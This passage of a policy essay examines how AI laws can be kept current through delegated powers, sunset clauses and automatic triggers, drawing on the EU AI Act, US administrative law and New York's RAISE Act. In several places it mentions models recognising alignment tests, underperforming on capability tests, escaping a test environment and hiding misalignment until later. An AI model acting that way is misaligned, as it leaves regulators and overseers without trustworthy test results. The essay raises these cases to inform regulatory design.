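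By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months and that experts and governments had urged an update. The drafters of the Code of Practice had assumed about 5 to 15 providers in the systemic-risk tier. In July Parliament and the Council kept Article 51(3) on the list of the Commission's powers. The Commission does not appear to have adopted an act changing the threshold, or published a draft of one, by December 2026.

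The Commission had clear reasons to hesitate. Raising the threshold would remove models from the tier that are more capable than those that worried legislators in 2023. Lowering it would bring in many smaller companies, some of them European, and would anger the two largest member states. But leaving the threshold alone also changes the law's effect. As training runs grow, more developers exceed 10²⁵ FLOP each year, while efficient models below that threshold become more capable without entering the tier. Delay therefore hurts firms that want a higher threshold and helps firms whose models are small but powerful.

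Nobody can easily force the Commission to decide. The word "shall" in Article 51(3) suggests a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the timing to the Commission, with no deadline. A deadline makes inaction easier to challenge in court, as a dispute over chemicals shows. An EU law on biocides, products such as disinfectants and insect repellents, gave the Commission until 13 December 2013 to adopt delegated acts with scientific criteria for substances that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline because it wanted to assess the economic impact first. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, nearly four years late.

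Legislators did set a deadline for one of the powers they added to the AI Act in 2026. The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 on when high-risk systems can skip requirements that product-safety law already covers. In a statement for the minutes of the Council of the EU, the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about this date and the date for another task. The Commission would probably also resist a deadline for the compute threshold, and the hormone case suggests it might miss one. A deadline would still give member states and Parliament a definite date to enforce.

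### Why the power does not reach Article 55

Article 97 lists every provision under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts. In the 2026 version, the list covers these subjects.

| Provisions | What the Commission can change |
| --- | --- |
| Articles 6(6), 6(7), 7(1) and 7(3) | Which AI systems count as high-risk |
| Article 2(13) | Which requirements high-risk systems can skip because product-safety law gives equal protection |
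| Articles 11(3) and 47(5) | The documents and declarations for high-risk systems |
| Articles 30(2), 43(5) and 43(6) | The assessment of high-risk systems and the notification of bodies that carry it out |
| Articles 51(3) and 52(4) | Which general-purpose models belong in the systemic-risk tier |
| Articles 53(5) and 53(6) | What developers of general-purpose models must document |

Article 55, which contains the duties that matter most for alignment, is not among the provisions the Commission can amend by delegated act. The Commission can use delegated acts to change the scope of these duties by deciding which developers have them. It cannot use such acts to add a test, raise a pass mark or make release depend on the result, so it has no direct control over the duties' stringency or the consequence of failing.

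Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or tests that developers run before putting a model on the market. If he is right, lowering the compute threshold would not bring them in, because their exclusion does not depend on compute. A model that escaped from a developer's own test environment might not be subject to Article 55, however much compute its training took.

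The Commission has somewhat more influence over the technical documentation that developers must keep. Annex XI of the Act lists what it must contain. For systemic-risk models, this includes a detailed description of the evaluation strategy and its results, and of any adversarial testing and alignment work. Under Article 53(6), the Commission can amend the annex in light of technological developments. It could, for instance, require developers to record the detection and false-alarm rates of each alignment test, or how often a model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. A firm that used a weak test would then have to record the weakness in documentation that the AI Office can ask to see, but the annex could not oblige the firm to replace the test.

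Developers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, but Article 43(6) allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts that require assessment by an independent body instead. Parliament and the Council could have given the Commission a similar power over the most capable general-purpose models, where independent assessment would be more valuable, but they did not.

Stricter methods for these models must therefore come through Article 55's reference to the state of the art, or through codes and standards. General-purpose models have no harmonised standards. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not requested any by then. The Commission points firms to the Code of Practice instead. The slow progress of standards for high-risk systems is not encouraging. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August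 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

The Act of 2024 also let the Commission set common rules for carrying out Article 55 if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. It would do this through an implementing act, which it adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states. Unlike the Code, these rules would bind every developer in the tier. But the Commission judged the Code adequate in August 2025. It is unclear whether it could still set common rules later on the ground that the Code no longer reflected the best alignment methods, and a firm would certainly argue that it could not.

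### Essential elements

Parliament and the Council could fill only part of the gap by adding Article 55 to the list, because Article 290 reserves the "essential elements" of a law for the legislature. The EU's Court of Justice explained this limit in *Parliament v Council* (Case C-355/10) in September 2012.

The case arose from an EU border control law that allowed the Council to adopt additional measures on surveillance, provided that they did not affect the law's essential elements. In 2010 the Council used this power to make rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. Under these rules, border guards could stop and search ships, arrest people on board and take them to a country outside the EU. The rules also covered rescues and where to land the people rescued. Parliament asked the Court to annul the rules, though it did not oppose their content.

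The Court agreed with Parliament. It held that a provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature because they involve weighing conflicting interests. Deciding what force border guards may use was such a choice, and it affected people's fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to make it. The Court left the rules in force until a new law replaced them, so that patrols could continue. The power in this case came from an older procedure, but the same limit applies to delegated acts.

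Moving the compute threshold by a moderate amount should pass this test, since Parliament and the Council chose to have a threshold and expressly asked the Commission to keep it current. A very large reduction would be easier to challenge. If the Commission lowered the threshold so far that hundreds of small firms had to carry out the full set of systemic-risk duties, those firms could argue that it had changed a political compromise while calling the change a technical update. The ambiguity of "state of the art" would help them, because a court would have to decide what Parliament and the Council wanted the threshold to achieve.

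For alignment, the legislature would probably have to decide the consequences of failing a test, while the Commission could update the testing methods. Whether a developer may release a model that has failed a test is a political choice, because it weighs commercial freedom and access to useful products against safety. Once the legislature had made that choice, the Commission could probably update an annex listing the accepted tests and their minimum detection rates. It could not add a release ban to Annex XI by calling it a documentation requirement.

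### Delegation in the United States

Congress can give federal agencies a similar power to update definitions and technical rules. The Constitution reserves legislative power for Congress, but under the nondelegation doctrine a statute is valid if it contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. According to the LawAI paper, the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Some commentators expected the Court to enforce the doctrine much more strictly.

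It declined to do so in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The case concerned a fund that pays for telephone and internet services for poor people, rural areas, schools and libraries. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications companies, and described universal service as an "evolving level" of services that the agency should redefine periodically as technology advances. The challengers wanted Congress to set a rate or a cap, but the Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress did not have to. The word "sufficient" barred the FCC from raising either less or more than the programme needed, and the statute set out which kinds of service deserved support.

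An AI statute could follow this example fairly closely. Congress might tell an agency to require alignment tests sufficient to detect stated kinds of dangerous behaviour, and to revise the tests as the science advances. The FCC also relied on a private company to work out how much money the fund needed. The Court allowed this because the company only advised and the agency made the decision. An AI agency could presumably use outside laboratories to measure a test's error rates, as long as they too only advised. That condition would matter if the laboratories had industry clients.

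The more immediate difficulty is that an agency must point to the statutory words that give it the power. Until 2024, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under the doctrine of *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency may still fill in details where Congress has clearly asked it to.

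The LawAI paper illustrates the change with a dispute over motors. A federal law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. In 2011 a court upheld the department's reading because it found the law ambiguous and the reading reasonable. Today the court would choose the better reading, and the department might well lose. An agency that stretched "frontier model" to cover a small but capable model would run the same risk, unless the statute expressly let it define the term.

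If Congress expressly authorises an agency to update only a compute threshold, the agency may be unable to switch to another measure when compute stops being useful. If Congress instead grants a very broad power, that power may conflict with the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorisation for rules of great economic or political significance. The safest wording would name each thing the agency may change (the threshold, the accepted tests, the form of proof) and state the purpose of changing it.

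American agencies are also slow to make rules. They must usually publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and allow at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites estimates from several agencies that range from six months to over four years for a new rule. The average is 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. Significant rules also need a White House review, which typically adds several months.

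Congress can shorten the process by setting deadlines or by letting an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. An agency can also skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule against selling advanced AI chips to China. A discovery that models can recognise a required alignment test might justify the same treatment, but routine improvements in testing would not.

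Another shortcut is to adopt someone else's standard. A federal regulation can only refer to a particular version of a standard, so the agency must make a new rule whenever the standard changes. But a statute can incorporate future versions. Federal law defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, an independent reference work, and Congress told the Consumer Product Safety Commission to incorporate later revisions of a private standard for toys. Incorporating future versions is fast, but it gives much of the decision to whoever writes the standard, which for alignment tests could easily be a committee of AI developers.

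### New York's RAISE Act

The federal nondelegation doctrine does not bind the states, which have their own rules on how much power a legislature can delegate. California's SB 53 requires recommendations for changes to its definitions but gives no agency the power to make those changes. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier developers that takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes further by creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules to carry out the act.

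It is less clear how much further the office can go. A general power to carry out a statute normally lets an agency decide matters such as what developers' reports must contain and how to submit them, but not rewrite the statute's definitions. The office could probably ask developers for more detail about their alignment tests, but it probably could not lower the act's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations or forbid the release of a model that failed a test.

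New York's courts have been strict with agencies that go beyond filling in details. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a ban on smoking in many indoor places. A public health council had issued the ban under a broad power to protect health, after the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on one. The court objected that the council had weighed health against economic interests on its own, exempting bars and other businesses, and had used little technical expertise. A technical rule about how to validate an alignment test would be easier to defend in court than a rule about which companies to exempt.

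### Predictability and bounded powers

Companies object to these powers because they cannot plan around a rule that an agency may change. A training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU threshold today. If the Commission lowers the threshold during training, the developer may have to hire evaluators, set up a risk framework and delay a release it has already promised to customers. Legislators also fear that an agency will use a law about extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots, or multiply the number of models covered.

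Arnold and Bernardo, writing for LawAI, think careful drafting can meet these objections. Besides predictable reviews, they want the law to specify which data and criteria the agency must consider, and to limit updates with a purpose clause. They suggest, for example, that updates might cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a stated harm. Another clause could require the agency to exclude models it confidently believes pose little or no risk.

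Article 51(3) has a purpose clause of a sort, but "reflect the state of the art" does not settle whether the threshold should track a fixed level of capability or a fixed position relative to the frontier. Arnold and Bernardo's wording is better. The first half of their test would follow the frontier upwards, and the second half would keep a smaller model in scope if it added to a particular danger. However, the Commission could no longer satisfy the test with a single compute figure for the frontier. It would also need some evidence of capability or risk for the models below.

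They accept this and recommend using the two kinds of threshold together. Compute is a good first filter, since developers can estimate it before training and cannot easily disguise it. Capability tests track the risk more closely but are harder to define and measure. For alignment, it would make sense to use compute to decide which developers must run the tests, and the results to decide what else they must do.

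A law could also limit the size of each change. This would reassure developers, but the limit must allow the threshold to keep up with the technology. If the Commission could lower the threshold by at most a factor of three each year, it could just keep pace with a threefold annual gain in training efficiency. If the annual gain were 5.3-fold, the upper estimate, the threshold would be about three times too high after two years, even if the Commission made the largest permitted cut both times. A long notice period would also make the threshold lag, although a delegated act can ease the transition by exempting training runs that began before its publication.

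If a change would burden particular firms, Arnold and Bernardo would rather adjust those firms' duties than move the threshold for everyone. A small company might have to report but not run every evaluation. A model might be exempted after months of use without contributing to the relevant risk. They would also consider an exemption for open-source models, which the agency could narrow only with stronger evidence than it needs for other changes. The exemption based on a clean record is the least suitable for alignment, because a misaligned model may behave well for months before it encounters a situation in which it misbehaves. For open-source models, the stronger evidence might come only after the developer had published the weights and could no longer recall the copies.

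Bounded powers therefore resolve most of the predictability objection, but only for changes the legislature authorised in advance. The AI Act gives the Commission a loosely bounded power to change the compute threshold but no power to change the tests. A better-designed Article 55 would state the duty to test and the consequence of failing, list the accepted tests in an annex, and let the Commission revise the annex on a fixed date each year. A short purpose clause could require each new test to detect, in current models, more of the faults the duty is meant to catch than the test it replaces.

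## Sunset provisions

A sunset provision ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. With a review clause or a delegated power, the old rule stays in force if nobody acts. If the EPA's long-neglected 1978 standard for lead in the air had carried a five-year sunset and nobody had renewed it, the United States would have had no such limit from 1983.

A sunset provision shifts the burden of action to a duty's supporters, who must win a majority every few years to keep it, while opponents need to block only one renewal.

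### What can expire

Legislators can put an end date on a whole law, on one duty in it, or on a power it delegates. They could also put one on a single test method.

| What expires | What remains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A whole law | Nothing, including the regulator's powers under it | Utah's AI Policy Act |
| One duty or ban | The rest of the law | The US ban on assault weapons, part of a 1994 crime law |
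| A delegated power | Rules already made under it | The European Commission's five-year power over the AI Act's compute threshold, which normally renews itself |
| One test method | The duty to test | An alignment test on a regulator's list |

In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier distinguishes sunsets that simply end a law from those that follow an evaluation. The first kind suits emergencies such as pandemics. For the second, legislators must decide how long the trial lasts, what criteria the evaluators use, how large a majority renewal needs, and whether a renewed law gets another end date or becomes permanent.

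### The argument for temporary duties

Colonial legislatures in America and the early Congresses used temporary statutes heavily. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that they have informational and distributive advantages over permanent ones. The informational advantage is that legislators who know little about a problem can act now and decide again after some experience. The distributive advantages concern who holds influence. For example, the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* says the threat of expiry gives US state legislatures a bargaining tool against agencies that the executive branch would otherwise dominate.

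Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, apply the informational argument to AI. Under a sunset, they write, a rule "must earn renewal with evidence", so lawmakers would have to check whether a requirement such as an audit reduces risk. They think this would guard against outdated rules and regulatory capture, but they doubt it will happen, because voters reward visible action more than patient experiment. They would rather leave most AI harms to the courts.

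Ranchordás (2015) recommends temporary rules when regulators cannot make informed predictions about a new product. If the technology may be dangerous, she instead suggests a sunrise clause, which announces safety measures in advance and gives innovators time to adjust. A summary of her conference paper, *The Innovation State* (2015), adds that regulators should experiment when they are unsure which rules are best, but not when they are unsure about risks to public health or safety.

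There is good reason to make the choice of test for hidden misalignment temporary, because nobody knows which test will prove best. But under Ranchordás' condition, uncertainty about how dangerous a misaligned model would be is a reason to keep the duty to test.

### How renewal can go wrong

An end date does not produce evidence by itself. Kysar (2011) finds that sunsets do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Frazier, who favours sunsets, concedes that they have often fallen short in practice. Legislators may win over opponents by promising a faithful review, but the temporary law can become permanent if the political mood changes or the evaluators leave out something critical. He thinks university researchers could set objective criteria and act as independent evaluators.

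Even good evidence may not decide a renewal vote. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends less on the merits of the temporary policy than on the permanent policy that returns if it lapses, and on whether certain key legislators find that permanent policy acceptable.

A simple model shows how a sunset provision could weaken an alignment duty. In the model, strictness runs from 0 (no duty) to 10, and the duty now stands at 6. Its supporters control what comes to a vote, but they need the support of one legislator, who judges each option by how close it is to 2. If the duty is permanent, supporters propose nothing and it stays at 6. If it is about to expire, rejecting renewal would leave it at 0, which is two steps from the legislator's ideal, so the strictest renewal that can pass is 4, whatever the tests have shown.

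In general, the strictest renewal that can pass is twice the deciding legislator's ideal. If an accident raised that ideal from 2 to 4, supporters could win a renewal at 8, but they could not have tightened a permanent duty beyond 6. A sunset can therefore help to tighten a duty when the deciding votes favour a fairly strict one, and help to weaken it when they favour a weak one.

Renewals also give firms a regular occasion to lobby. A developer that fails to defeat a duty in 2027 can try again in 2030, and a single success would end the duty.

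A sunset makes long-term spending on compliance less attractive too. Suppose a testing laboratory costs a developer $12 million, lasts six years and saves $3 million a year compared with hiring outside testers. Under a permanent duty the savings come to $18 million, so the laboratory is worth building. If the duty expires after three years, and the developer puts the chance of a three-year renewal at p, the expected savings in millions of dollars are

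9 + 9p.

The laboratory now pays for itself only if p is greater than one third. A developer that expects to defeat the renewal will probably run the cheapest tests that satisfy the regulator, and the public will learn less from the trial period. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams list lower-quality law and duplicated switching costs among the drawbacks of temporary law. A firm may pay once to adapt to a duty and again to adapt to its end.

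### State reviews

There is little research on how sunset provisions work in practice. In 2017, Bar-Siman-Tov noted in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* that there were few empirical studies, despite growing interest in the theory.

US states have the longest experience with sunset laws, which many of them adopted from the 1970s on. A law or regulatory board typically runs for four to twelve years before it is reviewed. According to the Mercatus Center, legislative staff or state auditors conduct the review and recommend letting the law or board expire, changing it or keeping it as it is.

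In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarises a 2025 statistical study he wrote with Jones. Sunsets for agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, though the size and durability of those gains varied considerably between states. Sunsets for rules showed benefits only where legislators exercised real oversight and the rule lapsed unless they acted. Otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines". Because the study measured economic gains and found only associations, it does not establish that sunsets make safety rules more protective. It does suggest that an end date achieves little if everyone expects automatic renewal.

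But politicians can also use a credible threat of expiry as leverage on unrelated issues. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. Nobody had seriously proposed that Texas stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor had held back the renewal bill to force a special session on other subjects, including which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and legislators renewed the board that summer. A politician could hold back the renewal of an alignment duty in the same way.

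### A weapons ban and a surveillance power

In September 1994 Congress passed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, and ordered a study of its effects. The ban exempted weapons and magazines that people already owned, so millions of them stayed in circulation.

Christopher Koper's 2004 evaluation for the US Justice Department found that the ban had no clear effect on gun violence. Koper thought it was too early to judge the ban, because the exempted stock would shrink only gradually, but he expected any effect to be small. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, then defeated the whole bill 90 to 8. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban expired in September.

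The research Congress had commissioned was careful, but ten years was too short for a conclusive answer, and the outcome depended on who controlled the agenda. An alignment duty could have the same problem if its effects took longer to appear than the sunset allowed. Validators could more easily measure how well a particular test detects planted faults, since they could do that within months.

By contrast, Congress extended surveillance powers that were due to expire. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, set an end date of December 2005 for sixteen of its provisions. In March 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. It renewed the other two provisions four times between December 2009 and May 2011. One of these, section 215, let the government demand business records, and the government was secretly using it to collect records of Americans'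 telephone calls in bulk. Most of the public and many legislators did not know.

Edward Snowden, a government contractor, exposed the programme in June 2013. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Section 215 lapsed on 1 June 2015. Congress restored it the next day without bulk collection and set it to expire in 2019. After a short extension, it lapsed again in March 2020, when the two chambers failed to agree on a new version.

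The renewals before 2013 uncovered little of the evidence that mattered. Most of it came from a leak and from an independent body with access to secret records, and the next end date gave Congress an occasion to act on it. Developers likewise hold most of the information about their models. A legislature renewing an alignment duty would know little more than when it first passed the duty, unless someone outside the companies had been able to test the models.

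### Utah's moving repeal date

Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024 requires some businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI, and it created a state office to study AI regulation. The Act was due to expire in May 2025, about a year after it took effect, but legislators extended it to July 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, 2025).

Utah's legislature postponed the repeal of the state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act by passing SB 332. Extending the repeal date is the bill's only stated purpose in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025). The bill went from proposal to enactment in 29 days, according to the dates in AGORA's *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)* (2025). Under the version of the state code that took effect on 7 May 2025, reproduced in the Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates*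 (2025), the Act ends on 1 July 2027.

Legislators were evidently still working on the subject, so this renewal was not purely automatic. Another bill of the same session, SB 226, set disclosure duties for consumer transactions and regulated services and added a safe harbour for businesses that make certain disclosures. It also extended the repeal date, according to the Utah Legislature's summary. But SB 332 did not make the extension depend on any finding about the Act's first year, and a year was in any case very little time to learn whether disclosure helps consumers.

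### The EU's temporary scanning rules

EU privacy law restricts how messaging services may inspect their users' messages. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that let providers voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material and the grooming of children. The exemption was due to end on 3 August 2024, by which time legislators hoped to have a permanent law. They had not passed one, so they extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

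The derogation required regular reports on how well the scanning worked. In December 2023, shortly before the first extension, an EU commissioner admitted in a statement published by the European Commission that not all providers and member states had submitted clear or complete data. The Commission's second report, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), found the same problems. Many governments sent their figures late, some sent only part of them, and providers did not use the standard reporting form, which the Commission had adopted only in November 2024.

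The error rates were hard to compare. For 2024, Google reported 0.54%, counting flagged items that its human reviewers then rejected. Meta reported 0.12%, counting only decisions it reversed after user complaints. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate. Yubo, a social app, reported 13% for new material and grooming, which are harder to detect than copies of known images. A regulator that let each AI developer define its own false-alarm rate would get figures that are similarly hard to compare.

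Three weeks after this report, the European Commission proposed a further extension to April 2028. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission wrote "Not applicable" under the headings for evaluation, consultation and expertise. It did not assess the impact because it saw no materially different option. In *Opinion 7/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU institutions on privacy, repeated two criticisms it had made in 2020 and 2024: the derogation gave no clear legal basis for processing people's data, and it lacked effective safeguards against indiscriminate scanning. By then the Council wanted to delete the end date.

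In March 2026 the European Parliament voted for an alternative, a shorter extension of the ePrivacy Directive derogation that would limit scanning to known child sexual abuse material and material flagged by users or trusted organisations. It also excluded messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. More than 800 scientists and researchers had warned Parliament about high error rates, according to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026). Talks with the Council reached an impasse on 16 March, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* reported. Parliament then rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, and the derogation lapsed on 3 April.

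The rules returned in July by a different procedural route. More members of Parliament voted to reject the Council's text (314) than to keep it (276), but rejection at this stage required an absolute majority of 361, as IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension* explains. Opponents, rather than supporters, now had to assemble a majority. Parliament did add its exclusion for encrypted messages, and the Council completed its approval on 23 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The revived rules run until 3 April 2028 and again cover grooming, as CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports.

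The end date forced a substantive debate, and opponents of scanning won a narrower law. The evidence had less influence. Reported errors were highest for new material and grooming, but the change both sides eventually accepted concerned encryption. Scanning also lost its legal basis for more than three months, although most people on both sides wanted some version of it to continue.

### When a sunset suits a safety duty

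A stricter privacy rule took effect when the EU derogation lapsed, but nothing would replace a lapsed duty to test AI models. During a three-month gap, a developer could publish the weights of an untested model, and the release could not be undone. A legislature should therefore not put an end date on the basic duty to test.

Sunsets are better suited to serious consequences based on weak evidence. A legislature might give a regulator the power, for two years, to block releases based on a new alignment test. If the regulator had not shown by then that the test's error rates were acceptable, the power would end and developers would go back to publishing their results. Sunsets also suit exemptions, because if nobody renews one, more developers come under the duty.

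The legislature can also let a test method expire while the duty to test remains. For example, a statute could require developers of frontier models to test for hidden misalignment, and a regulator could keep a list of accepted tests. Each test would come off the list 12 months after validators last measured its error rates on current models. Developers would then have to use another listed test or present validated error rates for one of their own.

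| | The duty expires | The test method expires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If nobody acts | Developers need not test | Developers must still test, but not with the old method |
| Who wants a prompt renewal | Supporters of the duty | Developers that rely on the method |
| What renewal requires | A majority in the legislature | Fresh evidence that the method works |
| Main danger | A period with no duty | A period with no accepted test |

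Under the US Paperwork Reduction Act, the White House budget office can approve a federal form for at most three years at a time, and the government cannot penalise people for ignoring a form that lacks valid approval. Federal appeals courts have rejected this defence from people charged with failing to file tax returns, because the duty to file comes from a statute, not from the form. An alignment law should likewise put the duty in the statute and the end dates in the regulator's list of tests. If both were in the list, a developer could argue that the duty had expired along with the test.

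This kind of expiry would also give developers a reason to help with validation, since they would lose a familiar test if nobody repeated the trials. But they might press the validators to renew an easy test, so the regulator should publish the new error rates and let outsiders challenge them before renewing a listing. It should also stagger the expiry dates. If every test expired in the same month, developers could plausibly claim that the law demanded the impossible, and the regulator might feel obliged to renew them all without new trials.

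## Automatic triggers, default rules and bans on loosening

Legislators can write rules that depend less on a regulator's willingness to act. An expiry date removes an alignment test from the regulator's list without anyone having to decide to remove it. A trigger starts or tightens a duty when a stated condition occurs, and a default rule takes effect if the regulator misses a deadline. Legislators can also forbid the regulator to weaken a standard once it has adopted it.

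### A start date that waited for standards

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and a year later for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. The standards that would have told firms how to comply were late, so in November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties begin only after it issued a decision confirming that adequate harmonised standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines existed. They would begin 6 months after the decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after for Annex I systems. If no decision came, they would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

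*The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, notes that the availability of standards alone would not have started the duties. The Commission would first have had to judge the support adequate, so only the final dates were fully automatic. The proposal's recital listed documents that might count as support but set no test of adequacy.

The trigger could have started the Annex III duties at most about ten months before the final date. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, so even an immediate decision would not have started them until late January 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date.

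Firms and governments preferred certainty. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), another law firm's briefing, advised clients to keep preparing because nobody knew when a decision would come. Denmark and Ireland supported fixed dates in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects governments' remarks on a later draft. Denmark also wanted guidance at least six months before the rules applied. The members of Parliament drafting its position replaced the Commission's decision with set dates. The industry federation FESI had asked for this, according to the European Outdoor Group.

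The European Parliament adopted that position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the Commission's two final dates and drops the trigger. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have support ready "in due time", but the duties begin even if that support isn't ready.

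In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency, according to Digital Policy Alert. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk duties excessive and complains that the EU only postponed them without fixing them.

### What each start date rewards

The two options give different results only if support is ready early.

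| Commission confirms adequate support | Annex III start under the proposal | Annex III start under the final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 1 May 2027 | 1 November 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 1 February 2028, or never | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

Under the proposal, a firm that wanted more time would have gained a day for each day the decision slipped, up to June 2027. Companies send experts to the committees that write standards, so some of the firms that stood to gain could also have slowed the work, even without bad faith, because an expert can always ask for another round of comments. Under a fixed date, firms have a reason to finish the work, because if the standards are late they must comply without a guide. However, a fixed date doesn't require anyone to comply sooner if the standards arrive early.

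A fixed date loses this advantage if firms expect legislators to move it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on another extension, but Parliament and the Council have already granted one because standards were late.

A later start also has a lasting effect, because under recital 39 a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. As Legal 500 notes, this may tempt companies to launch early, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An alignment duty with the same exemption would give developers a reason to release models just before it took effect. The law would also have to specify how much further training turns an old model into a new one.

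A legislature could still have an alignment duty begin when the methods needed to meet it are ready. For example, a duty to pass a test for hidden misalignment could begin six months after independent validators publish acceptable error rates for such a test. Developers should not decide whether those rates are acceptable. The law would also need a latest start date, and a duty that developers could meet on that date even if no test has been validated.

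### Duties that begin when a capability or harm appears

Skladany wants legislators to pass AI laws now that take effect only when certain events occur. He proposes a decision tree for AI's social effects. One set of laws would provide extra unemployment benefits if jobs disappear, and another would improve sick leave if employment grows. He prefers triggers and sliding scales for the models themselves. Once models reached a set benchmark, for instance, developers could no longer train them on material about human behavioural weaknesses. A sliding scale could require more capable chatbots to record their reasoning.

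Skladany thinks such laws would give developers stability because they would know beforehand what the law would require after each advance. Some developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have voluntarily promised particular safeguards if a model acquires a particular capability. He thinks these promises fall short because they do not bind every developer, carry no penalties and let each company decide which safeguards are sufficient.

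He leaves policymakers to choose the benchmarks, which is the hardest part. Governments already collect employment figures, which an AI developer cannot easily alter. But these figures can show a harm only after it has happened, and economists may disagree for years about whether AI caused it. Capability tests give earlier warning, but developers usually run them themselves.

Suppose a duty begins when a model solves at least 50 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a large pool. A model that can solve 55% of the pool has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50. If its developer can run the test five times with fresh tasks and report the lowest score, the chance of avoiding the duty rises to about 51%. The developer could also train the model to do badly on such tasks, or the model might detect the test and underperform without anyone intending it.

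An outside tester could remedy this by running the test and counting the highest score, but that could wrongly trigger the duty for weaker models. A model that can solve only 45% of the pool would have about a 64% chance of triggering it in five attempts. This error is acceptable if the duty is to undergo more tests, but not if it is a ban on release. A compute threshold is harder to manipulate than a score and can serve as a second trigger.

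Evidence of misalignment is a worse trigger for stricter duties than capability is. If a duty tightened whenever a developer found its model deceiving testers, the developers that looked hardest would face the strictest rules, and the others would have a reason not to look. A law can avoid this by requiring every developer whose models exceed a certain level of capability to carry out the same search for misalignment.

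### A ban unless the agency acts

In 1976 the US Congress gave the EPA 18 months to write its main rules on hazardous waste, but the agency took more than three and a half years. When Congress amended the law in November 1984, it attached consequences to the deadlines. For each group of wastes, the EPA had to say by a set date how companies must treat the waste before burying it. If the agency missed the date, companies could not put that waste in the ground unless they could prove that nothing would leak out of the site while the waste remained hazardous.

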